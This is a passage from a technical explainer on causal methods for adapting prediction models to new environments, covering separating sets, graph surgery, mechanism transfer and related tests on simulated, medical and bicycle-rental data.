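A separating set is a set of variables that d-separates the environment indicator from Y. If A is a separating set, P(Y | A) is an invariant conditional, so f¹(A) = f⁰(A) and the transfer bias is zero. The developer should choose the separating set that best predicts Y.

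The smoking example shows how the two biases trade off. A model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by the mean square of its total bias. That bias is entirely transfer bias for (X + Z)/2, which uses both inputs, and entirely incomplete-information bias for X alone.

| g in the new data | Mean squared transfer bias of (X + Z)/2 | Mean squared incomplete-information bias of X |
|---|---|---|
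| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column never reaches 1, whatever g is, while the transfer bias can grow without limit.

Magliacane and colleagues also conclude that, with enough data, a model that uses a separating set has the same error in the new environment as in the old ones. But if Y is harder to predict in older patients and the new hospital has more of them, the average error will rise even though P(Y | A) is unchanged. The developer can allow for this by using the unlabelled records to identify which old cases resemble the new patients, and giving those cases more weight.

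### What the method assumes

The method builds on Joint Causal Inference, a framework that Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen set out in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016). It puts the data from all environments into one table and adds columns, called context variables, that describe where each row came from. One of them, C₁, is 0 in the old environments and 1 in the new one. Others might record the dose of a drug, the laboratory or the patient's age. The remaining columns are system variables. The framework makes three optional assumptions:

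- Exogeneity: no system variable causes a context variable.
- Randomisation: no hidden variable affects both a context variable and a system variable.
- Genericity: the context variables don't cause one another, but every pair of them has a hidden common cause.

Magliacane and colleagues consider exogeneity the most important of these. It is easy to defend when the context is the patient's age, or an intervention that the experimenter chose before measuring anything. It may fail when a doctor chooses the treatment after examining the patient, if the examination results are among the system variables. It also fails if a hospital receives its patients because they are especially ill.

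Randomisation is harder to justify. It holds if an experimenter stirs a liquid full of cells before dividing it into batches, so that no property of a cell affects which batch it lands in. Even then, the technician or the time of day may differ between batches, so a difference between batches may not come from the chemical that the experimenter added. Methods based on independence tests can assume genericity without loss of generality if the context variables have no conditional independences among themselves, according to a result restated in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026).

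Magliacane and colleagues then add three assumptions of their own:

- The data contain the independences that d-separation implies and no others. This rules out coincidences such as two effects that cancel exactly.
- Any conditional independence that involves Y and holds in the old environments also holds in the new one. The new environment may have additional independences, for example because an intervention fixes a variable and so cuts it off from its usual causes.
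- C₁ has no direct effect on Y.

The last assumption is the strongest, but the problem seems impossible to solve without something like it. Suppose that in the new hospital's records, weight loss rises only half as fast with smoke exposure as before. Perhaps g has fallen to 0.5, in which case X is still the right prediction of Y from smoke exposure. Or perhaps the hospital finds cancers when they are half as extensive, so that Y = (X + e)/2 and g is still 1, in which case the right prediction is X/2. X and Z have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them with any number of unlabelled records. A screening programme could easily have the second effect, so a developer shouldn't take the assumption for granted even here.

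Magliacane and colleagues give gene deletion as a case where the assumption is reasonable. Deleting a gene directly changes only that gene's activity, so the assumption holds if the developer is predicting a different gene's activity. The assumption is more plausible when the intervention is precisely targeted, and a move to another hospital is much less precise than a gene deletion. The assumption is also less restrictive when the developer records more of the relevant variables, because an effect that passes through a recorded variable doesn't count as direct.

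Unlabelled data can sometimes confirm the assumption. Suppose we know that Y affects some variable D. If C₁ is independent of D given variables that include neither Y nor anything Y affects, then C₁ can't act directly on Y. If it did, the change in Y would also have affected D.

### Proving that a set separates

The developer can't test whether C₁ and Y are independent given A, because Y is missing whenever C₁ is 1. But other tests are possible. Those that don't involve Y can use all the data, and those that do can use the old data. Magliacane and colleagues combine the results as follows:

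1. Train a model on each possible set of inputs, using the old data, and rank the sets by accuracy.
2. Run the independence tests that the data allow.
3. Give the test results and the assumptions to a logic solver, a program that works out what follows from a list of rules. Ask it whether the first set on the list separates C₁ from Y.
4. If the solver proves that it does, predict Y from that set and stop. Otherwise, try the next set.
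5. If the solver can't prove this for any set, abstain.

Independence test results can be wrong, so the solver weights them and returns a confidence for each answer. Magliacane and colleagues accept a set if the confidence that it is a separating set is positive. If the tests become reliable as the data grow, the probability of a wrong decision about a set falls to zero.

The solver can neither prove nor refute that a set separates when the set does so in only some of the graphs that fit the evidence. Suppose the developer has records from one old hospital, and both smoke exposure and its relation to weight loss are different at the new one. The results of the independence tests fit both X → Y → Z, where smoke causes cancer, and X ← Y → Z, where cancer causes smoke. X is a separating set in the first graph, but in the second it is a common effect of C₁ and Y, so conditioning on it makes them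 dependent. No other set separates in every graph that fits, so the method abstains. A developer who must have a prediction can use another method, knowing that the transfer bias may be large.

A second old hospital can settle the matter, as Magliacane and colleagues show in their Example 2. Translated into the smoking example, the second hospital serves an area with more smokers but is otherwise the same. C₂ records which of the two old hospitals a patient came from. The old data then show that

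- C₂ and Y are dependent,
- C₂ and Y are independent given X, and
- C₂ and Z are independent given Y.

No system variable causes C₂ or shares a hidden cause with it, so the dependence between C₂ and Y must come from C₂ affecting Y. Conditioning on X removes this dependence, so the effect must run through X, which gives C₂ → X → Y. If Y caused X instead, C₂ and Y would be independent until we conditioned on X. A hidden common cause of X and Y would also leave C₂ and Y dependent given X.

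The third finding rules out that Z causes X or Y or shares a hidden cause with either, so Z is either an effect of Y or unrelated to it. C₁ has no direct effect on Y by assumption, so any path from C₁ to Y must go through X or Z. Conditioning on X blocks the path through X. The path through Z is blocked as long as the model leaves Z out, because the arrows from C₁ and Y meet there. X is therefore a separating set in every graph that fits the evidence. The developer has proved this even though g was 1 in all the old data.

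The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would return X and Z together here, because g was the same at both old hospitals. If g differs at the new hospital, that set is not invariant there.

The new hospital's unlabelled records can also show whether Z is safe. If the relation between X and Z has changed, C₁ must be acting on Z, which rules out using X and Z together. If it hasn't changed, the solver can accept both inputs, and the model keeps the extra accuracy. This works only if the test can detect the change. Magliacane and colleagues used partial correlation, which detects only linear relations. In the smoking example, where every variable has mean zero, a change in g leaves the partial correlation between C₁ and Z at zero, so the test would miss the change and the solver could wrongly accept Z.

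### Tests on simulated data and mice

Magliacane and colleagues generated 200 random linear models with three system variables, two context variables and up to two hidden variables. They drew 1,000 cases from each of three environments, one ordinary and two experimental. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on whichever inputs predicted best in the old data. Their own method started from the same ranking of inputs.

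The method gave an answer for 121 of the 200 models. On those, it predicted better than the random forest when the interventions were strong, and its advantage grew with their strength. It did worse when the interventions were scaled down to a tenth. Accuracy was also low with only 100 cases per environment, because the independence tests were less reliable. The simulations excluded direct effects of C₁ on Y, so they do not show what happens when the strongest assumption fails.

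The second test used blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and from mice with one of 13 genes deleted, about ten mice per gene. Magliacane and colleagues built 1,000 small datasets from them, each with three of 16 measurements and two of the gene deletions, and hid the values of Y for one of the deletions. The method abstained on 170 datasets. On the other 830, it was about as accurate as the random forest, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the method.

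With only ten mice, an independence test will often miss a real dependence, and the solver then treats the result as evidence of independence. This may be why the method abstained on only 17% of the mouse datasets, compared with about 40% of the simulated models, although the mouse data were much poorer. If so, developers can't rely on the method to abstain when they have too little data. The assumption about direct effects is also less plausible here than for gene activity, because a deleted gene might affect a blood measurement by many routes, and each dataset contained only two other measurements through which the effect could pass.

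### More variables

The method could handle about seven variables on a laptop, which is too few for most medical records. The numbers of possible sets and graphs grow very quickly with the number of variables. *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi, 2021) reports that the exhaustive search ran for 72 hours on 12 variables and then crashed without a result.

Javidian and colleagues address this by searching only the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of variables that makes Y independent of all the others. When there are no hidden variables, the blanket consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best separating sets lie within the blanket even when there are hidden common causes. A blanket often has ten variables or fewer, which makes the search feasible.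 The independence tests also become more reliable because they condition on fewer variables.

On a diabetes dataset, Javidian and colleagues used patients under 50 as the old environment and older patients as the new one. A model with four symptoms as inputs had a squared error of 0.29 on the older patients, compared with 0.221 for a model with only delayed healing and partial paralysis. The causal explanation is doubtful, though, because it requires these two conditions to help cause diabetes, and doctors usually regard slow healing as a result of the disease.

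On a cancer dataset, the method started from 100,000 inputs, kept 80 and classified 96.25% of cases correctly. AdaBoost, a standard classifier that ignores causal structure, achieved 96.87%. With a different algorithm for finding the Markov blanket, the method kept 167 inputs and its accuracy fell to 88.12%. The experiment shows that the method can run on data of this size, but not that the causal selection made predictions more accurate.

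Another difficulty is that outcomes are known only in the old data, where C₁ is always 0, so an algorithm that looks for the blanket there can't determine whether C₁ belongs to it. Javidian and colleagues suggest using some cases with known outcomes from the new environment, or a method for learning graphs from incomplete data. The first option relaxes the original problem, in which no outcomes from the new environment are known.

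Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, addresses the case where Y is missing throughout the new environment. The method compresses the variables in the blanket into a few numbers that retain what is useful for predicting Y, then predicts Y from those numbers. In a simulation where a large group of inputs outside the blanket reversed their relation to the causes of Y, the version restricted to the blanket explained 82% of the variance of Y in the new environment. The version with all inputs did far worse than predicting the average.

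Javidian also proves that the two versions are equivalent for linear Gaussian models with exactly known covariances, because inputs outside the blanket add nothing. The failure therefore probably came from estimating too many relations from limited data. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes P(Y | blanket) is invariant. In the smoking example, the blanket contains both X and Z, so the method would keep Z and fail when g changes.

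### Modelling the mechanism that changed

A separating set protects the model by leaving out any input that might mislead it. But if the developer knows which mechanism changed, they may be able to use the unlabelled data to work out how it changed, and the model can then keep the affected input.

Suppose we know that only g differs at the new hospital. The slope of a regression of Z on X in its records is then an estimate of g, and needs no known outcomes. The best predictor for that value of g is

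(X + gZ) / (1 + g²),

which has an error of 1/(1 + g²), never more than that of X alone.

*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for cases where the developer doesn't know in advance what changes. The method learns a graph from several old environments and identifies the mechanisms that differ between them. Each of these mechanisms has a hidden parameter θ, which is constant within an environment but may differ between environments. Neural networks learn how each mechanism depends on its θ. In the new environment, the method infers which values of θ are likely given the inputs, and averages the predictions of Y over them. To predict Y, it only needs to adjust the mechanisms of Y and its direct effects, and only needs the inputs in Y's Markov blanket.

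The graph doesn't have to be causal. For example, suppose a disease causes symptoms, and patients choose a clinic based on how severe their symptoms are. P(disease | symptoms) is then the same at every clinic, so an arrow from symptoms to disease correctly describes how the clinics differ, even though the causal arrow points the other way.

Unlike Magliacane and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues allow the mechanism of Y itself to change, so different changes can again produce the same unlabelled data. In one of their examples, an input is the sum of Y and noise, and the variances of both may change, but unlabelled data show only the total variance. The method therefore relies on a prior distribution for each θ, which the developer can learn from how much the mechanism varied among the old environments. The prior can make some explanations much more likely than others, but it will mislead if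 the new environment differs in an unprecedented way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on locating a device in a hallway from the strength of Wi-Fi signals, which drifts over time. They trained on two time periods and predicted the location in a third, choosing among 19 places. Accuracy was 71%, 85% and 83%, depending on which period was the new one, and no alternative exceeded 49%. The gain was much smaller on blood cells from new patients, where accuracy was 96.8%, against 95.7% for a neural network trained on pooled data from three patients. On handwritten digits with altered backgrounds, the method reached 89.9%, against 68.7% for the best alternative, but another method was slightly better on plain digits.

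These results are stronger than those from the mouse experiment, at least where the environments differ a great deal. They also required considerable computing time, about six hours for the Wi-Fi data with 69 variables.

### Adding a few known outcomes

*Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer* (Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) makes nearly the opposite assumption about what changes. It assumes that the equations relating the variables are the same in every environment and that only the distributions of the independent noise terms differ. The method needs a few complete records from the new environment, including Y, but it can learn a lot from them.

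In the smoking example with g fixed at 1, each complete record gives three independent terms: X, e = Y − X and n = Z − Y. Six patients give six values of each term, which the developer can recombine into 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 artificial patients, all consistent with the same equations. In practice, Teshima and colleagues first have to use a neural network to learn the equations from many old environments. They then train the predictor on the real and artificial cases together.

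They tested this on petrol consumption in 18 countries, treating each country in turn as the new environment with six known records. In 12 countries, the method had a lower average error than a model trained on the six records alone, and in the other six its error was higher. For the United States, its error was about a third of that model's. Simply adding the other countries' data to the six records often increased the error.

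The assumption of shared equations may be plausible for hospitals that follow the same treatment rules, but it fails if a hospital follows different rules or if g changes. The method also assumes that the developer has recorded all the relevant variables. Teshima and colleagues see their method as complementing that of Magliacane and colleagues, which suits fields such as genomics where the environments differ by deliberate interventions.

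Known outcomes can also help determine whether the accuracy lost by using a separating set is justified. Kostin and colleagues train a candidate model on each plausible set of inputs, using the old data, and another model on the new cases alone. They discard the candidates that disagree too strongly with that model. If none is left, they use the model trained on the new cases. Otherwise, they take a weighted average of the remaining candidates, discard those too far from the average, and repeat. They prove that, given enough new cases, the error is at worst of the same order as that of a model trained only on the new cases.

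In the simulated version of the skin cancer example, three of the four inputs shift by an amount t. The model with all inputs has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, while the model with the best invariant set has an error of 1/2 whatever t is. The model with all inputs has the lower error until t reaches about 1.22, but its error rises to 1.33 at t = 3.

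## Using a causal diagram to remove the parts that change

The subset search and the logic solver protect a model by leaving inputs out. Sometimes they have to leave out every input, even though the inputs carry plenty of stable information. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) keeps more of that information by removing the mechanisms that may change from a causal model and predicting from the rest. The method needs no data from the new environment, but the developer has to draw the causal graph and mark the mechanisms that may change.

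In the main example, a hospital wants to predict lung cancer, T, from chest pain, C, and aspirin use, A. (T is the target, which the other examples call Y.) Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, K, causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors often prescribe aspirin to smokers. The hospital's records don't include smoking. The arrows in the causal diagram are K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C.

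The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain should be the same at every hospital, but the prescribing policy, P(A | K), will vary. The developer marks this difference by adding a selection node with an arrow into A. This turns the causal graph into a selection diagram, in which selection nodes mark the mechanisms that may differ between environments. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced these diagrams in 2011 to study when findings from one population hold in another.

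A variable with an arrow from a selection node is called mutable. Its mechanism may change by any amount, while the mechanisms of all other variables must stay the same. A predictor is stable if it does not depend on the mechanisms of the mutable variables.

### Why choosing inputs fails here

Subbaswamy and colleagues use the term graph pruning for choosing a subset of inputs given which the target is independent of the selection nodes. The methods of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues and of Magliacane and colleagues are both of this kind. In the lung cancer example, two paths connect the selection node to T:

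- selection node → A ← K → T, which runs through smoking, and
- selection node → A → C ← T, which runs through chest pain.

A model that uses aspirin conditions on a collider and so opens the path through smoking. A model that uses only chest pain opens both paths, because chest pain is a collider and is also downstream of aspirin. Using both inputs still leaves the path through smoking open. The only stable choice is to use neither and predict the overall cancer rate for every patient.

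Some invented numbers show the size of the problem:

- 30% of patients smoke.
- 20% of smokers and 5% of other patients have lung cancer, which makes 9.5% overall.
- At the training hospital, 80% of smokers and 10% of others take aspirin. At the new hospital, the rates are 10% and 80%.
- Among aspirin takers, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain.

At the training hospital, 77% of aspirin takers smoke, so taking aspirin is a sign of smoking and therefore of cancer. An ordinary model learns this association and predicts a 54% risk of cancer for an aspirin taker with chest pain. At the new hospital, only 5% of aspirin takers smoke, and the true risk for such a patient is 27%.

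### Graph surgery

The joint distribution of the four variables is the product of their mechanisms:

P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K) × P(C | T, A).

Graph surgery deletes the factor that may change, P(A | K). In the graph, this removes every arrow into A, including the one from the selection node. What remains is the distribution under an intervention on A:

P(K, T, C | do(A)) = P(K) × P(T | K) × P(C | T, A).

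K is hidden, so the next step is to sum over its values. Only the first two factors contain K, and their sum is P(T). Therefore

P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T) × P(C | T, A).

For a patient whose chest pain is known, dividing by the total over both values of T gives the risk of cancer:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A).

The developer can estimate both factors from the training records without knowing who smokes or changing any patient's treatment. The notation do(A) means that the formula includes the patient's actual aspirin use but does not use it as evidence about whether the patient smokes.

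For an aspirin taker with chest pain, the product is 0.095 × 0.6 = 0.057 with cancer and 0.905 × 0.1 = 0.0905 without it. The risk of cancer is 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.0905), or 39%.

| Risk for an aspirin taker with chest pain | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 54% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | 54% | 54% |
| Graph pruning | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Graph surgery | 39% | 39% |

The 39% figure is stable. It would be correct at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking, but it is not the true risk at either of these hospitals.

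This can lead to worse decisions at the training hospital. Suppose doctors there scan everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 50%. If they used the surgery predictor, they would not scan aspirin takers with chest pain, although more than half of them have cancer. The prescribing policy also has to change a lot before the surgery predictor is more accurate for these patients. If non-smokers keep taking aspirin at the old rate, the ordinary model stays closer to the true risk until the rate among smokers falls from 80% to about 24%.

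Recording smoking would be better still. Including K as an input blocks the path through smoking, and an ordinary model then gives stable risks of 60% for smokers and 24% for non-smokers with the same symptoms and treatment. Surgery is useful when the developer can't collect this information.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example of how much accuracy pruning can lose. Y has ten direct causes and shares a hidden cause with an unstable input W. Another input, Z, is a copy of Y 90% of the time and a copy of W otherwise. A classifier that uses the ten causes and W has error rates of 1% and 4% in the two training environments, but 49% in the new one. Pruning has to discard Z along with W, because conditioning on Z would open a path from W's selection node to Y. A classifier that uses only the ten remaining causes has an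 error rate of 20% in all three environments, while one that outputs Z has error rates of 3% and 5% in the training environments and 4% in the new one.

Surgery can keep Z because it accounts for W's effect on Z without using W to infer the hidden cause. With the probabilities in this example, the most likely value of Y after surgery on W always equals Z, so the surgery classifier makes the same predictions as the one that outputs Z. Its error in the new environment is about a fifth of pruning's.

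### The search and the ID algorithm

The lung cancer formula was easy to derive by hand. For larger graphs, Subbaswamy and colleagues use a search:

1. Replace each hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow between the recorded variables it affects. If a selection node points to a hidden variable, redirect it to the recorded variables that this hidden variable affects.
2. List the mutable variables, M.
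3. For each subset Z of the remaining inputs, consider the distribution P(Y | Z, do(M)).
4. Ask the ID algorithm whether the training distribution determines this quantity and, if so, by what formula.
5. Repeat the question with an intervention on Y as well, since the algorithm can sometimes find a formula for the distribution of Y's effects when it can't find one for Y.
6. Fit each term of each formula with any suitable model, and measure the resulting predictor's error on held-out training data.
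7. Return the predictor with the lowest error. If no distribution had a formula, report failure.

The ID algorithm, which Jin Tian, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl developed between 2002 and 2006, takes a graph and an intervention and returns a formula that contains only ordinary probabilities, or reports that none exists. It first groups the recorded variables that double-headed arrows connect, directly or through other variables. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per group. The algorithm can remove a variable's mechanism if the variable's group contains none of its direct effects. In the lung cancer example, A and T form one group because of smoking, and C is alone. A's only direct effect is C, so the algorithm can remove A's mechanism.

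When the algorithm fails, the interventional distribution is not identifiable. This means at least two causal models fit the same graph and training distribution but predict different effects of the intervention. More records of the same kind can't show which model is right.

For example, heart disease can also cause chest pain, so the graph should perhaps include an arrow from smoking to pain. All three recorded variables would then be in one group. In the data, relief from aspirin would be mixed up with the extra pain of the smokers who take it, and P(T | C, do(A)) would have no formula. The search would still succeed with an empty Z, because P(T | do(A)) is P(T), which gives every patient a 9.5% risk, as pruning does.

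If no subset works, the developer has to record more variables or assume more about the form of the mechanisms. Alternatively, the developer can use Jalaldoust and colleagues' method to compute an upper limit on a given predictor's error over all the causal models that fit the diagram and the data.

Step 5 is needed when the target itself is mutable. Suppose the share of smokers also differs between hospitals. Smoking is hidden, so the search marks both aspirin and cancer as mutable. Then no set of inputs is stable, not even the empty one. Surgery removes the mechanisms of both variables and keeps only P(C | T, A).

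The method then rescales this factor so that the values for cancer and no cancer add up to 1. For an aspirin taker with chest pain, that gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. This would be the patient's risk if half of all patients had cancer, so it isn't an estimate of the real risk. It does correctly show that cancer is more likely when a patient has chest pain. A hospital that knows its cancer rate could put that rate back into the formula.

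### Guarantees and their limits

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the search is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable to the marked changes, and complete, meaning that if it fails, no predictor obtained by this kind of surgery is stable. Both results assume that the diagram is correct. Every predictor that pruning can find is also a surgery predictor, but the lung cancer example shows that surgery can find some that pruning can't.

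A stable predictor may not have the lowest worst-case error. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery achieves the lowest worst-case error if the full interventional distribution, which uses all the other inputs, is identifiable and meets one of two conditions. Either it reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution, or its value does not depend on the mutable variables. The lung cancer predictor meets neither condition, because it still uses A to interpret the chest pain.

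Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, show that in such cases, using all the stable information can increase the worst-case error. An invented example explains why. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Without a certain drug, all the sick and 10% of the healthy have a symptom. With the drug, nobody has it. Surgery on the drug's mechanism gives three possible risks:

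- 53% for an untreated patient with the symptom,
- 0% for an untreated patient without it, and
- 10% for a treated patient, whose lack of symptoms is uninformative.

Now suppose a hospital gives the drug to all of its sick patients and to nobody else. The predictor assigns every sick patient a 10% risk and a tenth of the healthy patients a 53% risk. Its mean squared error is 0.106, which is worse than the 0.09 from assigning everyone a 10% risk.

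The search also picks its final predictor by error on data from the training environment, which may be a poor guide to error elsewhere. Liu and colleagues instead estimate each candidate's worst-case error. They tested this by using brain scans and other data to predict how well people with and without Alzheimer's disease coped with everyday activities. They divided the people into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The highest squared error in any test group was 1.399 for an ordinary model, 1.165 for the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 1.069 for surgery and 0.890 for their method. Candidates with a lower error on the training groups tended to have a higher maximum error on the test groups.

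They also shortened the search. The 25 stable inputs have about 34 million subsets, and trying them all would have taken an estimated 6.4 years. But many subsets lead to the same predictor, because some inputs add nothing once others are known. Grouping these subsets left 25,307 candidates, and the search took 42 hours.

### Tests on simulated patients and bicycle rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues first simulated the lung cancer graph with continuous variables and linear mechanisms. They gave the surgery method 1,000 cases from one environment. Ordinary regression and the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had 10,000 cases from ten environments with different prescribing policies. They tested all three methods in 50,000 new environments over 500 repetitions.

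Only the surgery predictor was consistently stable. The subset search should have returned the empty set, but in 70% of repetitions it kept both inputs, giving the same predictor as ordinary regression. When the mechanism of cancer changed instead of the prescribing policy, no stable subset existed, and the search kept both inputs in 60% of repetitions.

The test's design favoured stability, though. The strength of the prescribing effect was typically around 1 in the training environments but ranged from −100 to 100 in the new ones. For policies close to those in the training data, ordinary regression had the lowest error.

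Their real data were 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals over two years. They predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. For each year, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. Nobody knew the true graph, so they proposed one in which hidden seasonal factors affect both the weather and the rentals, and marked temperature, humidity and wind as mutable. They also tested anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a size the developer chooses.

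| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Subset search | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
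| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest mean squared error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this competitive and point out that surgery tended to do better in the seasons where ordinary regression did badly. But its average error over the eight tests was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression. It also had the highest error in the table, 54.8, a poor result for a method meant to protect against the worst case. The proposed diagram may be wrong, or the linear models fitted to each term may be too simple.

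### Adjusting an input instead of removing it

The year before, Subbaswamy and Saria proposed another way to keep the stable part of an unstable input. Their example in *Counterfactual Normalization* is a hospital that screens for meningitis, a disease that lowers blood pressure. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure. Their use is an unstable proxy for smoking, which is not recorded, so neither beta blocker use nor blood pressure is a safe input. The method estimates what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug and uses that estimate as the input.

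To do this, the developer fits an equation for blood pressure on the training data, with one term for meningitis and one for the drug, and subtracts the drug's term from each reading. This assumes that the two effects add together without interacting. If beta blockers lowered blood pressure more in patients with meningitis, the right amount to subtract would depend on the diagnosis, which is what the model has to predict. Graph surgery doesn't need this assumption.

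In a simulated move to a new hospital, the AUC of a model with the raw inputs fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A model with the adjusted reading had an AUC of 0.96 at the old hospital and 0.97 at the new one. This improvement depends on an accurate adjustment. When Subbaswamy and Saria added enough noise to the adjusted readings, the model did worse at the new hospital than one that kept the unstable inputs.

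They also tested the method on records of 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects blood clotting. They distorted the training data by discarding 90% of the patients who had received a relevant treatment but did not have sepsis, which made treatment look like a sign of the disease. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a model finds most of the cases with few false alarms.

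On data with the same distortion, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the adjusted model 0.38. On undistorted data, the ordinary model scored 0.24 and the adjusted model 0.30. Both scores fell partly because sepsis was rarer in the undistorted data (1.4% of patients, compared with 2%), and this measure tends to be lower for rarer conditions. But the rate was the same for both models, so the change in which one scored higher is good evidence that the adjustment helped against this artificial distortion.

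Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance*, place all these methods on three levels, according to how precisely they remove unstable arrows from the graph:

1. Conditioning, as in pruning, can only block whole paths, so it often loses stable information along with the unstable.
2. Intervening, as in surgery, removes all the arrows into a mutable variable and keeps the arrows out of it.
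3. Computing a counterfactual value can remove a single arrow.

Any stable predictor from one level can also be expressed at the next, but the higher levels need stronger assumptions. In the smoking example with X, Y and Z, suppose a hidden illness causes both cancer and weight loss. Surgery on Z removes the arrow from the illness as well as the unstable arrow from Y. A counterfactual could remove only the unstable arrow, by subtracting the effect of the cancer from the patient's weight loss, but the developer would need to know the extent of the cancer. In practice, the third level is most useful when the unstable effect comes from a recorded input, such as beta blocker use.

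Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria also examine when a stable model is the better choice. In a simulation, they drew the strength of an unstable arrow at random around its training value of 5. The model that used the arrow had a lower average error than the stable model until the standard deviation of the arrow's strength exceeded about 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher at every standard deviation they tried.

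They found a similar pattern in the bicycle data, where they trained random forests on one season at a time. In the other seasons, a model with all the inputs had an average error of 51. A model with only humidity and wind speed, the inputs the subset search had selected, had a higher average error of 58, but its errors spanned a range of only 35, compared with 105 for the full model.

### Learning the diagram from data

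Few developers could draw a correct graph of 18 medical variables. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) therefore learns as much of the graph as possible from the data of several environments. Like the method of Magliacane and colleagues, it runs independence tests on the combined data, with the environment as an extra variable. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which shows the arrowheads that the tests determine and marks uncertain directions with circles.

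The graph also shows which mechanisms may have differed between the environments. The developer decides which of these to mark as mutable, and the method searches for an interventional distribution that is stable in every graph consistent with the data. The search uses an extension of the ID algorithm to partial graphs. Nobody had proved that extension complete, so a failed search might have missed a stable predictor.

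Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals. They added one simulated input, the time of day of laboratory tests. At Hospital 1, patients who died were more likely to have had morning tests. At Hospital 2, test time was unrelated to death, and at Hospital 3, patients who died were less likely to have had morning tests.

According to the graph, 12 variables might have mechanisms that differ between hospitals. Subbaswamy and Saria marked only two as mutable, the test time and the type of admission, because these reflect hospital policy. They trained one model protected against changes in those two and, for comparison, one protected against changes in all 12 and one with no protection. All three models were trained at Hospital 1, and the table gives their median AUCs.

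| Protected against | Inputs used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Two policy variables | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All 12 variables | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Protecting against everything gave the lowest AUC at all three hospitals, even at Hospital 3, where the ordinary model relied on a reversed relation. A developer who marks every mechanism that might change can therefore do more harm than the shift would. Protecting against changes in the two policy variables raised the AUC by only 0.01 and 0.02 at the new hospitals and lowered it by 0.05 at the old one. It also made models trained at different hospitals rank patients by risk more consistently, raising the median rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.86.

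Subbaswamy and Saria learned the graph from the records of all three hospitals, so the test hospitals were not entirely unknown. Their reason for leaving physiological variables unmarked is also debatable. They argue that a change in physiology, for instance because of different treatments, is clinically important and should affect the predictions. But a model trained at Hospital 1 can't learn the new relation between physiology and death, so it will keep applying the old one.

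### When the diagram is wrong

The guarantees of all these methods depend on a diagram that may be wrong. In the lung cancer example, arrows or hidden causes connect every pair of recorded variables, so the diagram implies no independence that a developer could test. No amount of data from the training hospital could therefore reveal an error in the diagram.

Suppose smoking directly causes chest pain, but the developer left that arrow out of the diagram. Among aspirin takers without cancer, let 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have chest pain, and keep the other numbers as before. The true risk for an aspirin taker with chest pain at the new hospital is now 38%. The ordinary model gives 34%, and surgery based on the wrong diagram gives 21%, so surgery makes the prediction worse. Its result is also no longer stable, because P(C | T, A) now depends on how many aspirin takers smoke.

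Data from a second hospital could expose this error. According to the diagram, the share of cancer-free aspirin takers who have chest pain should be the same everywhere, but in this example it is 24% at the training hospital and 6% at the new one. A developer with records from several hospitals can check each unmarked mechanism this way before relying on the diagram, if the hospitals differ in the relevant respects. The developer can also repeat the search with several plausible diagrams and see how much the predictions vary.

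A missing selection node is harder to catch if the mechanism has not changed yet. Data-driven methods have the same weakness, but a diagram at least shows other people which changes the developer considered, so a doctor can point out a missing one.

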